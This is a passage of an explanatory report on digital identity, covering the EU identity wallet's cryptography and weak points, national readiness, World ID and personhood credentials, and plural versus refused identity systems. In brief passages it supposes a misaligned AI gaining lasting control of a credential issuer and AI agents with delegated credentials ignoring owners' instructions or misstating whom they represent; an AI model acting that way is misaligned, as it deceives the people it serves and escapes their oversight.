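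The bank also never sees the key attestation. It trusts Elena's hardware because the Italian issuer did. In an early German design paper, the interior ministry (BMI) expected relying parties to receive proof of the wallet's status at each presentation. But *The two EU Wallet Unit Attestations* (ITU, June 2026), a set of workshop slides, describes the app's attestation as limited to issuance. If a wallet provider discovers that an app is compromised, the bank is therefore protected only when the issuer cancels the credentials in it.

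### Selective disclosure and linkability

The wallet uses salted hashes to hide the attributes that Elena doesn't share. For each attribute *a*, the issuer picks a random number *r*, the salt, and computes *h* = H(*r*, *a*), where H is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. The issuer signs the list of hashes and Elena's public key. To prove that she is over 18, Elena sends the signed list and the values *r* and *a* for that attribute only. The relying party recomputes *h* and checks that it is in the list. Without salts, it could also work out her date of birth by hashing the about 40,000 dates in the last 110 years and looking for a match.

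The drawback is that the hashes, the public key and the issuer's signature are unique to each credential. If Elena shows the same credential to a casino and a newspaper, the two companies can compare these values and discover that they have the same visitor, although neither knows her name.

In June 2024, cryptographers including Carsten Baum, Jan Camenisch and Anja Lehmann raised this problem in *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity's ARF*. They argued that the design could not meet the law's privacy requirements and recommended anonymous credentials, which let a wallet prove it holds a valid signature without revealing the signature. The law requires techniques that prevent linking where a service doesn't need to identify the user. According to slides from HPI, the German institute where Lehmann works, the published text misprinted "unlinkability" as "unlikeability" until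 a correction on 9 April 2025.

The framework now partly addresses this problem. Every credential must have a new key, and the framework recommends that issuers supply batches of single-use copies, each with its own key. The casino and the newspaper then receive different values, so they can't link Elena's visits by comparing them.

The issuer can still link a credential to its holder, because it created all the copies. *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (II)*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of an issuer that keeps the unique values it puts into proofs of age. If a website passes on a value it received, the issuer learns who visited. According to Rufini and Visconti, the framework leaves some of this risk in place because salted hashes cannot fully eliminate it, and relies on organisational measures and audits as a deterrent. The cryptographers' criticism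 therefore still applies to a state that obtains a website's records.

Single-use keys also make it harder to tell whether two credentials belong to one person. In a test with two Android phones, Rufini and Visconti got the Commission's reference software to accept one user's identity credential and another user's university degree as belonging to the same person, though all the signatures were genuine. They propose an extra credential in which an issuer certifies that certain keys come from the same secure hardware. It would add about 0.42 milliseconds to a check and keep the user's visits unlinkable. The attack needs a willing accomplice, so it threatens employers and licensing bodies more than it threatens Elena.

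Disclosing only the necessary facts also depends on what people agree to share. In *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets*, Zingg, Kostiainen and colleagues (2026) surveyed users and found that about 20 per cent disclosed their official ID to news websites. The survey suggests that many people will approve whatever a site asks for, though it can't show how they will behave with real wallets. The researchers also tested an assistant that shows experts' recommendations and other users' opinions before the user decides.

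### What corrupting each component would allow

Each presentation relies on several components that somebody could corrupt, and they differ greatly in reach.

| Corrupted component | What an attacker could do | People within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer's signing key | Create valid credentials in real or invented names | People in one state, and relying parties in all 27 |
| Wallet provider | Vouch for unsafe keys, alter the app or disable wallets | Every user of that wallet |
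| Remote hardware that holds users' keys | Sign as those users | Every user whose key it holds, possibly most of a country's |
| Trusted list | Add a false issuer or remove a genuine one | Everyone who deals with relying parties that use the list |
| Phone operating system | Trick users into approving requests, or approve in their place | Wallet users on that system in every state |
| One relying party's software | Accept false credentials | That organisation's customers |

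A thief with the key Italy uses to sign credentials could create one in Elena's name and bind it to his own phone. The Danish bank would find nothing wrong with it. The EDPS warns that where several providers recognise each other's credentials, security depends on the weakest provider, which could create false credentials for the others' users. Europe has some protection against this. If the thief used the Italian key to impersonate a Dane, the bank would see an Italian credential and have to match it to a Danish customer's existing account. Opening new accounts would be easier. Italy could replace the key, but relying parties would then have to reject all genuine credentials signed with the old key until the issuer reissued them.

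A corrupt wallet provider can't write a new name into a credential, since the issuer signs it, but it could attest that a key is in secure hardware when it is in ordinary software, where an attacker can copy it. Rufini and Visconti note that the framework doesn't specify how a provider should verify where a key is. An altered app could also show Elena one request while sending the data for another. *Enabling SSI-Compliant Use of EUDI Wallet Credentials through Trusted Execution Environment* (2026) adds that wallet providers can identify users at all times. The law restricts what providers may collect about usage and requires them to keep wallet data logically separate from their other data, but a dishonest provider could ignore these rules, and they wouldn't stop an intruder.

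The framework allows four places for a user's private key: the phone maker's own security chip, a separate chip or eSIM in the phone, a smartcard, or a remote hardware security module, which is a tamper-resistant machine in a data centre. A remote module can protect people whose phones lack a suitable chip, and someone who steals the phone doesn't get the key. But one installation may hold the keys of millions of people. An attacker who controlled the software that signals to the module that a user has approved a signature could order signatures without extracting the keys. The attacker would also need a copy of each victim's credential, which might be obtained from the app or a backup. An outage of the module would cut off all its users at once, so it is a single point of failure as well as a possible single point of compromise.

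Anyone who can add a name to a trusted list doesn't need to steal an issuer's key, because relying parties will accept the attacker's own. Removing Italy's issuer from the list would shut some 59 million people out of services that rely on the wallet. The lists are public, but people can notice a false entry only if they compare the list with what it should contain. According to slides from an ITU (2026) workshop, the lists name wallet providers but not each type of key-holding device. There is no central list of approved chips, so issuers have to assess the hardware themselves from the provider's certificates.

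Secure hardware stops the operating system from copying Elena's key but can't verify that she understood what she approved. A corrupted system could display a false request or capture her PIN. Nearly all European phones run Google's Android or Apple's iOS, so 27 separately built wallets could fail together. UIDAI's software kit creates the same kind of common-cause failure among Indian banks. According to the ITU slides from June, there is also a gap in the evidence that Apple phones supply about apps and keys.

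Sokolov points out that certification examines the wallet but not the separate software that a relying party, such as a bank, uses to verify credentials. He inspected three public code bases and found that they already contained substantial checks but didn't produce a common record that would let an outsider establish which version and settings had accepted a given credential. He doesn't claim that private systems lack such records, and his study has not been peer-reviewed.

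### Do wallets recentralise identity?

Konstantinidis, Mavridis and Markakis (2026), in *The Decentralisation Paradox in Digital Identity*, argue that wallets redistribute centralisation without eliminating it. People no longer depend on one company to log them in everywhere, but somebody still has to decide which issuers to accept, certify the apps and maintain the lists. In practice this is usually a government or another large institution. They cite the EU wallet as a system that appears to give users control while institutions keep strong oversight. Their argument is conceptual, as they acknowledge, and they don't measure how much power any of these bodies gains.

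Bundesdruckerei says that Germany's wallet will store personal attributes on the citizen's phone. If so, an intruder could not copy every German's wallet data from one server, but could still attack the national registers from which the state issues identities. The promise of decentralisation is therefore largely sound with respect to storage.

The design also has a cloud component that serves as a trust anchor. Biometric Update's *Germany's EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe's implementation gap* reports that technical experts whom the opposition Left Party brought to the Bundestag questioned its security and complained about a lack of transparency. If the component holds users' private keys, as the framework's remote option permits, it will be a central target even if Bundesdruckerei is right that no database of attributes exists, because an intruder might be able to act in users' names.

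The law requires wallet software to be open source, but member states may withhold the code of certain components that don't run on the user's device. The cloud service is one such component, so outsiders have less chance to inspect it. The German government has rejected descriptions of the project as chaotic and says critics misunderstand agile development, in which programmers release software in small steps. That may answer complaints about the pace of the work, but not the objection to the cloud component.

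The German case therefore supports the recentralisation argument about authority. A breach would still be more contained than in a single European system, because an intruder in the German component would not control Italian keys. Shared designs weaken that protection. Romania is adopting Germany's model, and the Commission offers all member states reusable reference code. Reuse saves work and may prevent amateurish mistakes, but a fault in the shared code could appear in several national wallets.

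### Objections that better cryptography does not answer

In *On the (Privacy) Harms of the European Digital Identity Framework*, Knabenhans, Veitch and colleagues (2026) question how much a better technical design would achieve, whereas the 2024 feedback assumed it could make the wallet private. They modelled an ideal wallet that reveals only what its functions require, then traced how even this information could lead to harm. They concluded that privacy technology reduces the flow of information but is not enough to prevent the harms of digital identity to individuals and society.

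Six of the seven researchers (Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues) explain the reasoning in a shorter paper, *On Digital Identity Frameworks and Wallets and their Privacy Harms to Consumers*. They argue that when people can send certified data with one tap, more companies will ask for it, and data brokers will value it more highly than what people type into forms. Many planned uses require a name or an account number, and hiding other attributes then doesn't prevent tracking. Proof of age can exclude people who have no suitable phone or official papers, even if it reveals nothing else about them. The researchers also accept that some harms depend on design choices. They credit the EU with planning unlinkable credentials and criticise Switzerland for relying on batches, although the version of the European framework that Rufini and Visconti examined relies on batches too.

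This analysis explains how harm could arise but doesn't estimate how often it would. Its strongest point is that making checks easy encourages more of them. The official safeguard requires companies to register and declare what they will request. Chatel and colleagues object that the regulation doesn't control which attributes companies ask for. Declarations make excessive requests visible, but they will reduce them only if national authorities reject companies that declare more than they need.

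European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-rights groups, attacked the rules themselves. In EDRi's *The eID Wallet still doesn't deserve your full trust* (2026), published in March, it made four objections to the Commission's draft amendments:

- they weakened the safeguards against tracking and linking users;
- they made the processing of facial biometric data mandatory, which the regulation had not foreseen;
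- they interpreted the right to use a pseudonym so narrowly that identifying users would become the norm;
- they made registration certificates optional, so that users would have to judge each request for themselves.

The European Commission had invited comments on the drafts until 5 March. On 15 July it amended four of the core acts through Implementing Regulation 2026/1731, which *eIDAS*, a guide for developers, describes as an update to current standards and specifications. A Commission official, Madis Ehastu, later said the July rules provide a common technical base that gives member states more certainty. EDRi's complaints concern a separate issue.

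The framework has moved toward EDRi's position on registration certificates. Sokolov reads version 3.0.0 as requiring a relying party to include an applicable certificate in its request. But the framework isn't law, and a separate act, Implementing Regulation 2025/848, covers registration. Germany's plans give some support to EDRi's worry about pseudonyms, because the first release of its wallet will not offer pseudonymous logins. The facial-data rule would also weaken the argument that a signature can replace the selfie, at least if relying parties start comparing faces again.

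### Readiness in early December 2026

Most member states will probably not have a complete wallet by 24 December. El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reports a count that Geert Peters of the company Mobile ID gave at a conference in Riga in October. Only Italy, Greece and Denmark said they were ready to launch. Six states, including Spain, had test versions, 17 said they were working on it, and Bulgaria said it would be late.

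Other counts differ, partly because some include older national apps that governments are converting. In September, Mediapool named only Bulgaria, Germany and the Netherlands as late, which is hard to reconcile with reports from Sweden and Finland. Biometric Update's *Finland, Bulgaria establish oversight for EUDI Wallet, but differ in practical readiness* gives 2027 as the expected date for the Finnish wallet. Biometric Update's *Digital identity wallet deadlines collide with expanding use cases* reported that Cyprus was still inviting bids for its wallet.

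| State | Latest reported position in autumn 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, Denmark | Ready to launch | El Español |
| Greece | Ready to launch; in private testing a month earlier | El Español; Biometric Update |
| France | Among the most advanced, but not among Peters's three | Biometric Update; El Español |
| Spain | Test version | El Español |
| Germany | Launch on 2 January 2027, without electronic signatures or payments at first | Biometric Update |
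| Finland | Law in force, wallet expected in 2027 | Biometric Update |
| Netherlands | End of 2027, after an unsuccessful pilot | Mediapool |
| Sweden | 2028 at the earliest | Biometric Update |
| Cyprus | Inviting bids to upgrade its public-service app | Biometric Update |
| Bulgaria | Will miss the deadline | El Español |

Peters blamed member states for starting late and the Commission for changing the specifications while states were building their wallets. He said the latest framework had added 300 functions. Early tests showed that the wallets didn't yet work well together. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026) reports on a testing event in late 2025 with wallets from 11 member states. Participants' products passed 74 per cent of 570 tests against each other, but only 44 per cent of 101 tests against the Commission's reference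 software.

Certification is further behind. The law requires wallets to be certified, and ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, is preparing a common scheme and took comments on it until 30 April. Until that scheme is ready, states have to use national ones. Shortly before the deadline, Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* found no national wallet listed as certified on the Commission's eIDAS Dashboard. Jon Ølnes of the identity company Signicat thought it could take until late 2027 to meet all the formal requirements, so some states may launch wallets before they are certified.

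Fred Slikker, who runs the wallet company Digidentity, doubted that regulators would issue fines on the first day and expected relying parties to wait for the system to mature. One practical reason to wait is that the Commission's trusted list was still empty in October, according to Peters. If the list is still empty at launch, Elena's Danish bank will have no official way to confirm that the key on her credential belongs to Italy's issuer.

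## World ID, personhood credentials and the case for proving only that one is human

A discussion forum does not need to know who Elena is. It needs to know that she is a person, and that the thousand other accounts that joined the same morning do not all belong to one program. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a credential that answers only that question. The 32 researchers, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Harvard and elsewhere, argue that cheap AI lets one operator run crowds of convincing fake people. Without a better tool, they fear, websites will start demanding everybody's legal identity. An issuer of personhood credentials has to meet two requirements:

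1. *Credential limit.* The issuer gives each person at most one credential. It checks at enrolment whether the applicant already has one, and it makes credentials expire or asks holders to authenticate again, so that stolen or transferred ones stop working.
2. *Unlinkable pseudonymity.* The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

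Adler and colleagues leave the choice of method open. In one common construction, a man named Tomás has a secret number *s* on his phone that the issuer never sees. When he joins a forum with the identifier *d*, the phone computes a pseudonym *p* = H(*s*, *d*), where H is a one-way function like the one in the European wallet. It sends the forum *p* and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that *p* comes from a validly issued secret without revealing which one. If Tomás tries to join again, *p* is the same and the forum can refuse him. A ticket seller has a different *d*, so it receives a different *p*, and nobody can tell from comparing the two values that they belong to the same man. The issuer cannot compute *p* without *s*, so, unlike the issuer of a European wallet credential, it cannot trace Tomás from a website's records.

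The credential limit is most useful where the number of participants matters. Adler and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Communications Commission, which received nearly 18 million bot-generated comments when it consulted the public on internet rules in 2017. If every comment had required a credential, the people running the bots could have filed only one comment for each credential they controlled. Bans would also work better, since a banned user could not return with a new email address.

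### Two things AI cannot do

Adler and colleagues base the security of these credentials on two limits of AI. First, AI cannot pass as a person offline, so an issuer should prevent it from enrolling as one by asking for evidence from the physical world, such as an in-person visit or a passport that somebody had to appear in person to get. Second, AI cannot fabricate a credential because it cannot break sound cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

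This is a more reliable basis than that of a selfie check, which assumes software can tell a living face from a generated one. But it only rules out forgery by a machine working alone, and an attacker can still fill a service with fake people without overcoming either limit.

One way is to corrupt the issuer. As with the European wallet, someone who controls the issuer can create valid credentials for people who do not exist. Deduplication doesn't catch these credentials, because it only detects people who enrol more than once. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that an issuer might exploit weaknesses that only it knows about, or become less trustworthy as its staff changes, and they suggest outside audits. Their privacy requirement makes such audits harder. An auditor of Aadhaar could pick records at random and visit the people, but an issuer that keeps almost no information about its holders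 cannot tell an auditor where to find them. The difficulty of auditing would help anyone who gained lasting control of an issuer, including a misaligned AI.

Buying credentials is simpler, because the seller is a real person who enrolled honestly. If a service doesn't limit how often a credential can be used, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and hand them to bots. They compare this to CAPTCHA solving, where workers are already paid a fraction of a cent for each puzzle meant to keep bots out. Some holders will be forced to give up their credentials, for instance if an employer or a relative controls their phone.

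Buying personhood credentials would be expensive for a very large campaign but affordable for a small one. Matt Moynahan, who runs the security company GetReal, says a 19-year-old in Nairobi might have signed up to World ID for $40 worth of tokens. If credentials sold for that price, filing 18 million comments with one credential each would cost $720 million, assuming that many people were willing to sell. A thousand credentials would cost $40,000, and the buyer could reuse them on every other service that accepts them. A forum that caught the buyer could not warn the other services, because the same credentials would appear there under different pseudonyms.

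Ordinary accounts already have buyers. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground market for registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. The estimate covers accounts that are easy to create, so it doesn't show what a personhood credential would sell for or how many holders would sell.

Expiry dates force a buyer to go back to the seller, but they do little against renting, because the seller stays available. If Tomás can easily cancel a lost or stolen credential and get a new one, a thief gains little by stealing it. But a banned user could then report his own credential lost, receive a new secret and return under new pseudonyms.

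### Enrolling at an Orb

World ID is the largest attempt to build such a system, although Adler and colleagues did not assess whether it meets their requirements. Alex Blania and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, in 2019. The project launched in 2023 as Worldcoin and offered people cryptocurrency in exchange for iris scans.

To enrol, Tomás looks into an Orb, a device about the size of a football that photographs his irises and face. Birchall (2026) reports in *How to save the internet* that software turns the iris pattern into a 12,800-digit code. According to the company, the Orb encrypts the biometric data, sends it to his phone and then deletes it. World still needs something to compare him with to find out whether he has enrolled before.

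Two codes from the same eye differ in relatively few digits, while codes from different eyes differ in about half. World compares them by secure multi-party computation, in which several computers (nodes) calculate a result from data that none of them can read. A standard method is to split each digit *x* into shares. The software picks a random number *a* and gives node *i* the share *x* + *a*·*i*, modulo a fixed prime. One share alone looks random, but any two define a straight line whose value at *i* = 0 is *x*. The nodes can do arithmetic on the shares to count the digits in which two codes differ, and so check whether Tomás matches an existing record without reconstructing either code.

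Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* reports that Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, stores the anonymised iris data. Nethermind runs the computation with the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a research centre at Berkeley. Tools for Humanity and the World Foundation, the project's non-commercial arm, run none of the nodes.

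Jeff John Roberts, writing in Fortune's newsletter *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026), says the technology creates no central database of individuals. This is fair for names and photographs, but World does keep data derived from iris codes, because no system can recognise a second enrolment without keeping something from the first. The privacy of that data depends on the operators not pooling their shares. Least Authority, a company that audited an early version with two nodes, said it assumed that each node stored only its own shares. It also described the nodes as reporting their result to the sign-up service. If somebody corrupted that service so that it ignored the result, World would enrol the same person twice even if the nodes worked correctly.

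Software mistakes can have the same effect. In an audit of the proofs that accompany the shares, Least Authority found that a missing check on the slope would have let an attacker sign up multiple times, getting around the credential limit without breaking any cryptography.

As with Aadhaar, false matches become more likely as the register grows. With 18 million records, World would need a false-match rate of about one in 18 billion per comparison to meet NIST's limit for such searches. Tools for Humanity wants to verify everyone on Earth, and with eight billion records the rate would have to be about one in eight trillion. Anyone World mistook for a duplicate might also find it hard to appeal. UIDAI's reviewers can look at both records, but if World works as described, the other person's photographs exist only on that person's phone.

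### Three levels of verification

People can now get a World ID without visiting an Orb. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* lists three levels of verification: a selfie, an official identity document, and an iris scan at an Orb. Each company that accepts World ID decides which level it requires.

The argument from AI's two limits applies fully only to the Orb. A selfie has no offline component, and an injection attack can defeat it, just as it can defeat Ruth's. A document originates offline, which satisfies Adler and colleagues, but they also warn that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a supposed driving licence.

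World reserves the label "Proof of Human" for people who have been to an Orb. By October 2026 its app was available in more than 150 countries, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), so many people who have no Orb nearby can install it. Because all three levels are called World ID, users may assume that a site has checked more than it has.

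### Users and customers

In the spring of 2026 World claimed about 17.9 million sign-ups, three times the 6 million it had announced in July 2024. Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report that only about 1.1 million were in North America. Tiago Sada, chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, said users had presented their credentials 150 million times since the launch, an average of about eight times each. That suggests many people enrolled and then found little use for the credential. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* puts the number of users at 450 million, which is probably a mistake because it is so far from the company's own figure.

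World is trying to give the credential more uses. Tinder is extending a Japanese pilot to the United States, DocuSign is testing whether World ID can confirm that a human signed a document, and Shopify and Okta have integrations under way. Ticketing is the most natural fit, because sellers need to limit how many tickets each person buys but don't need to know who the buyers are. The musician Anderson .Paak used World's Concert Kit to reserve 1,000 tickets for verified humans, and the system reportedly blocked more than 100,000 attempts by bots. That claim comes from a company event and doesn't show how many of the verified buyers intended to resell their tickets.

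In June 2026 Tools for Humanity laid off part of its 500-person team and said it would charge apps that verify users. It also planned to shrink its presence in most markets and concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. In October it released its verification tool for Zoom, with Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds among the first partners. Bain Capital is an investor in the project, so its adoption is weaker evidence of demand than an independent customer's would be.

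### Bans, fines and suspensions

Regulators have mainly objected to how World collects biometrics. Fortune (2024) reported in April that various European countries had banned the Orbs, which left Germany as the only European market where World could still collect biometric data. Adler and colleagues report that governments had lifted some of their restrictions by August 2024.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed investigations of World in Bavaria, Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and Spain in 2025, and said that some led to fines and demands to delete data. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* adds that Hong Kong and Portugal had also banned World or taken enforcement action. In October 2025 the Philippine privacy commission ordered Tools for Humanity to stop all data processing, and Biometric Update reported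 that the company would appeal.

Enforcement hasn't always driven World out. It now concentrates on five countries, including Germany and South Korea, and Birchall found that Orbs had reached high streets and shopping centres in Britain and Germany. Still, a system that needs special hardware gives governments a simple way to block access. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile state could keep the hardware out of the country or take control of it to deny credentials to dissidents.

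### Altman's two roles

Altman chairs Tools for Humanity and is chief executive of OpenAI. Birchall points out that Altman is helping to make the internet harder to trust while backing a product promoted as a way to restore that trust. The objection is partly commercial, because each more convincing image model OpenAI releases enlarges the market for proof of humanity. It is also about power, because if World succeeded, one man would have influence over both a leading AI developer and a system for determining who counts as human online.

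Roberts quotes Sada as replying that "you don't have to give Sam or any of us your photo" and that everything is open source and auditable. Trevor Traina, the company's chief business officer, adds that identity infrastructure should not belong only to governments or large technology companies, and that World has to become a decentralised protocol owned by everyone.

These answers deal with privacy better than with power. Anyone can read the published code, but Tomás can't confirm that the Orb in front of him is running it. World has moved some control away from its founders. According to Biometric Update's *World rebrand comes with governance shuffle, promise of decentralized ownership*, Altman was not among the four directors of the World Foundation in October 2024, and Tools for Humanity no longer called itself the parent company. But Tools for Humanity still develops the software, sets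 the commercial strategy and chooses the markets. Altman still chairs it, so the commercial conflict remains even if he never acts on it.

The academic case for personhood credentials is also connected to OpenAI. Adler and Hitzig both listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and the group thanked an employee of Tools for Humanity for his contributions. They disclosed Altman's two positions and said they were not endorsing World ID. Their argument allows for other issuers, including governments, and favours having several, so it doesn't depend on trusting Altman.

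### Which human is speaking?

Suppose Tomás enrols honestly at an Orb, opens a verified account under Ruth's name and writes to her mother asking for money. His credential is valid, and the site correctly verifies that he is human. He could add a deepfake of Ruth's face or voice and still pass the check, because an ordinary personhood credential is not tied to a face, voice or name.

Adler and colleagues accept this but reply that a service can suspend an impersonator's credential once it catches him, and they expect the threat of suspension to deter others. This should work against romance scams that need hundreds of profiles. It is much weaker against someone who needs to deceive one finance department once and will not mind losing the account.

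World's tool for Zoom goes further by comparing faces. Clubic's *World, de Sam Altman, veut protéger les réunions Zoom grâce au scan* describes the process. A participant who has been to an Orb links her World ID to her Zoom account. During the meeting she receives a notification on her phone and takes a selfie. Software compares the signed picture from the Orb, the selfie, and the video the other participants see. If all three match, a badge appears on her video tile. According to ITPro's *Zoom launches new verification features to tackle AI impersonation*, the comparison takes place on her device and Zoom receives no personal data.

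This would probably have prevented the deepfaked conference in Hong Kong if the firm had required badges, because an impostor showing a colleague's face would not have matched his own Orb picture. The method also makes a bought credential less useful, because the buyer's face does not match it. But it brings back a selfie check, so an attacker who had the victim's unlocked phone and could feed a deepfake into both the selfie and the meeting might pass.

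Roberts writes that the badge signals that participants are who they claim to be. Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings* describes the badge more narrowly, as confirming that a participant is human and matches their own enrolment record. This is more accurate, since World doesn't certify names. A fraudster could show his own face, get a genuine badge and introduce himself as the new auditor to people who have never met the real one. To prevent this, the employer has to do its own identity proofing to make sure that the World ID linked to the auditor's account is hers.

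Moynahan also criticises World for verifying people at a single moment. The meeting's organisers decide how long a badge stays valid, and a long period gives someone else time to take over the call. World replies that its new protocol includes session management that lets a company confirm the same verified human is still present. The Zoom tool analyses only the video, and a cloned voice on an ordinary telephone call goes unchecked.

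Delegation to AI agents further weakens the link with a human. In March 2026 World introduced AgentKit, a set of developer tools that lets a verified person lend their World ID to an agent. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that the agent can then prove that a unique person is behind it without revealing who. According to Unchained, the user generates a software key and links it to an agent such as Claude Code or Codex.

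| Check | What it establishes | Impersonation that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential alone | A human obtained the credential | Its holder can use someone else's name, face or voice |
| World's face comparison on Zoom | The face on screen matches the credential holder's Orb picture | The holder can give a false name to people who don't know the face |
| AgentKit | A verified human delegated a World ID to the agent | The agent can misstate whom it represents or what that person authorised |

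A site that accepts such agents can still limit each person to a few, which would make it harder for one buyer to flood an auction with fake bids. But the site cannot easily distinguish someone who delegates to a shopping assistant from someone who rents a credential to a bot operator, since both have authorised a program to use their World ID. An agent that ignores its owner's instructions can also present the same proof as one that follows them. Okta and Vercel are working with World on a stricter check that a real human approved a particular action. That would help owners control their agents, though a shop dealing with an agent would still not know who its owner was.

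## The case for several independent identity systems, or for none

With Aadhaar, the European wallet and World ID, banks and websites put most of their trust in one register, one national issuer and one company, respectively. Pluralists think people should be able to prove who they are through many issuers and several kinds of evidence, with none dominant. Refusers think any identity layer that everybody depends on makes a society brittle, even if it has many issuers.

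### Plural identity

The best-known pluralist is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a record that many computers maintain under common rules without a central operator. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), Buterin accepts that zero-knowledge proofs solve much of the privacy problem, but he thinks limiting each person to one identity does harm even when the cryptography works perfectly.

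Suppose Tomás posts on a social network under his own name and keeps a second account, under an invented name, to write about an illness. If the network accepted only World ID and allowed one account per credential, he would have to give up one of the accounts. A government or an employer could also force him to reveal the secret number behind his pseudonyms and then use it to list every account he holds. Buterin points out that the United States has begun to require visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. Allowing everyone exactly five identities would not help much, because anyone who knew the rule would demand all five.

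Free and unlimited identities would let one operator pose as a crowd, and a flat fee would let the rich do the same. Buterin's ideal is for *N* identities to cost an amount proportional to *N*². He argues from voting that someone with ten times another voter's resources can buy ten times the votes and, with ten times as much at stake, values each vote ten times as much. Together, the votes are worth 100 times as much to the richer voter, and only a price that grows at the same rate cancels the advantage. With a base price of $40, two identities would cost Tomás $160, and a thousand would cost a bot operator $40 million, compared with $40,000 at a flat price.

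It is hard to see how anyone could charge such a price, since an operator who pays a thousand strangers $40 each appears in the system as a thousand separate people. Buterin concedes that the ideal is difficult to reach and suggests two approximations. The first, which he calls implicit plural identity, is today's situation. Most services accept several forms of ID, and the more forms someone already has, the less worthwhile it is to get another. In the second, explicit plural identity, members of a community vouch for one another. Buterin developed this idea with the economist Glen Weyl and Puja Ohlhaver in a 2022 paper, *Decentralized Society*, which proposed that people collect non-transferable tokens from employers, universities and other groups, and that others judge them by the whole pattern of these ties.

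Buterin describes some working examples in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023). To join Proof of Humanity, an applicant publishes a video of herself, pays a deposit, and gets an existing member to vouch for her. Anyone can then challenge the entry in an online court, and she loses the deposit if the court finds the video false. Circles has no central list of verified people for an intruder to corrupt. Each user's software determines whether to trust a newcomer based on that user's own position in the network of acquaintances.

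In the same essay he compared vouching with two kinds of biometric check. His ratings, from July 2023, are judgements and not measurements:

| Method | Resistance to fake people | Resistance to central control | Ease of joining | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching | High, if members do it well | Fairly high | Fairly low | Low |
| Biometrics on ordinary devices | Low | Fairly high | High | Fairly low |
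| Biometrics on special hardware, such as the Orb | Medium | Fairly low | Medium | Fairly high |

Buterin expected biometrics on ordinary devices to remain useful for only another year or two. The Ahmedabad fraud suggests he was roughly right, at least in the version where a video made from one photograph passed Aadhaar's face check. Because each method has weaknesses, he wants to combine all three. The system would use biometrics to enrol the first tens of millions of people, then rely more on vouching as the network grew.

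The practical advantage of several identity systems is that a person can use another when one fails. Someone whose damaged eyes prevent an iris scan may have a passport, and a stateless person may have neighbours who can vouch for her. But the benefit disappears if one form of ID comes close to universal use, because services can then demand it alone. Buterin considers this the biggest risk from projects that try to include everybody. Aadhaar has probably reached that point in India.

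Buterin warns that vouching networks may also come to favour easy routes that depend on official documents, because most people are too lazy to spend time reporting who is real. A network that did this would reproduce the state's list of citizens. Well-connected people can also collect more identities than others. Plural identity therefore needs continual upkeep, and it is not clear who would pay for it.

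### Refusing a universal identity layer

In *The Digital Identity Event Horizon*, a report for the research organisation New Design Congress, Diehm and Royer (2026) argue that "digital identity creates brittle societies". An identity system reduces a person to data, which institutions use to decide what she may do. As more services rely on the same data, it becomes more valuable to steal and errors in it do more damage. Diehm and Royer add that harm can occur even when identification works as its designers intended. In their hypothetical example, a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade a customer to transfer her savings, and her bank refuses a refund because its records show that she approved the payment with her own biometric.

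Diehm and Royer's main example is Estonia. In 2014 an advocate of its digital identity cards claimed that there had been no fraud in 12 years. In October of that year, they report, a vulnerability entered the card system. It weakened the cryptography of more than 750,000 active cards and went unnoticed for three years. This is good evidence of brittleness, since one flaw affected most card users while the system seemed to work.

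Their other Estonian evidence is weaker. They cite the billions of dollars in suspicious transactions that passed through Danske Bank's Estonian branch, but by their own account the bank accepted inadequate documents and ignored warning signs. A different identity card would hardly have changed that. They also report that Estonians lost €21.5 million to cyber and payment fraud in 2023, but they do not compare Estonia with a similar country that has no such cards, so it is unclear whether the cards increased or reduced fraud.

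They raise a separate danger in the United States, where they say the Department of Government Efficiency took over the government's identity systems and in June 2025 unveiled a searchable national citizenship database. Access controls do little against people whom the government itself lets in. This applies whatever one thinks of that administration, because a register remains after the government that promised to use it carefully has left office.

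Diehm and Royer reject plural identity as an answer. In their view, projects that split identity among contexts, or give people custody of their own credentials, still wrongly assume that a person can prove who she is by presenting the right data. They also observe that separate accounts tend to become linked in practice. People reuse email addresses and passwords, so a thief who steals them from one company may be able to open a person's other accounts too.

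Their proposals are more moderate than their tone. They concede that the need for trustworthy digital identity is "more pressing than ever". They want designers to keep identity data in separate compartments so that one theft is not catastrophic, and companies to be legally liable for the harm their systems cause. Their strictest demand is that governments abandon any public system that does not work for every human body and mind. They suggest that human staff and personal relationships might include people whom technology cannot.

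The demand for complete inclusion is hard to apply consistently. In the talk *Proof of Personhood* (2021), the computer scientist Bryan Ford listed what different schemes require of people: a passport or birth certificate, a smartphone, money, time, the ability to travel, or friends. An office with human clerks excludes people who cannot reach it, and a system of personal relationships excludes people who know nobody. Ghisi Devi's case supports a more modest rule that no one should lose a pension because a digital check failed, and that an official must be able to confirm the person's identity another way.

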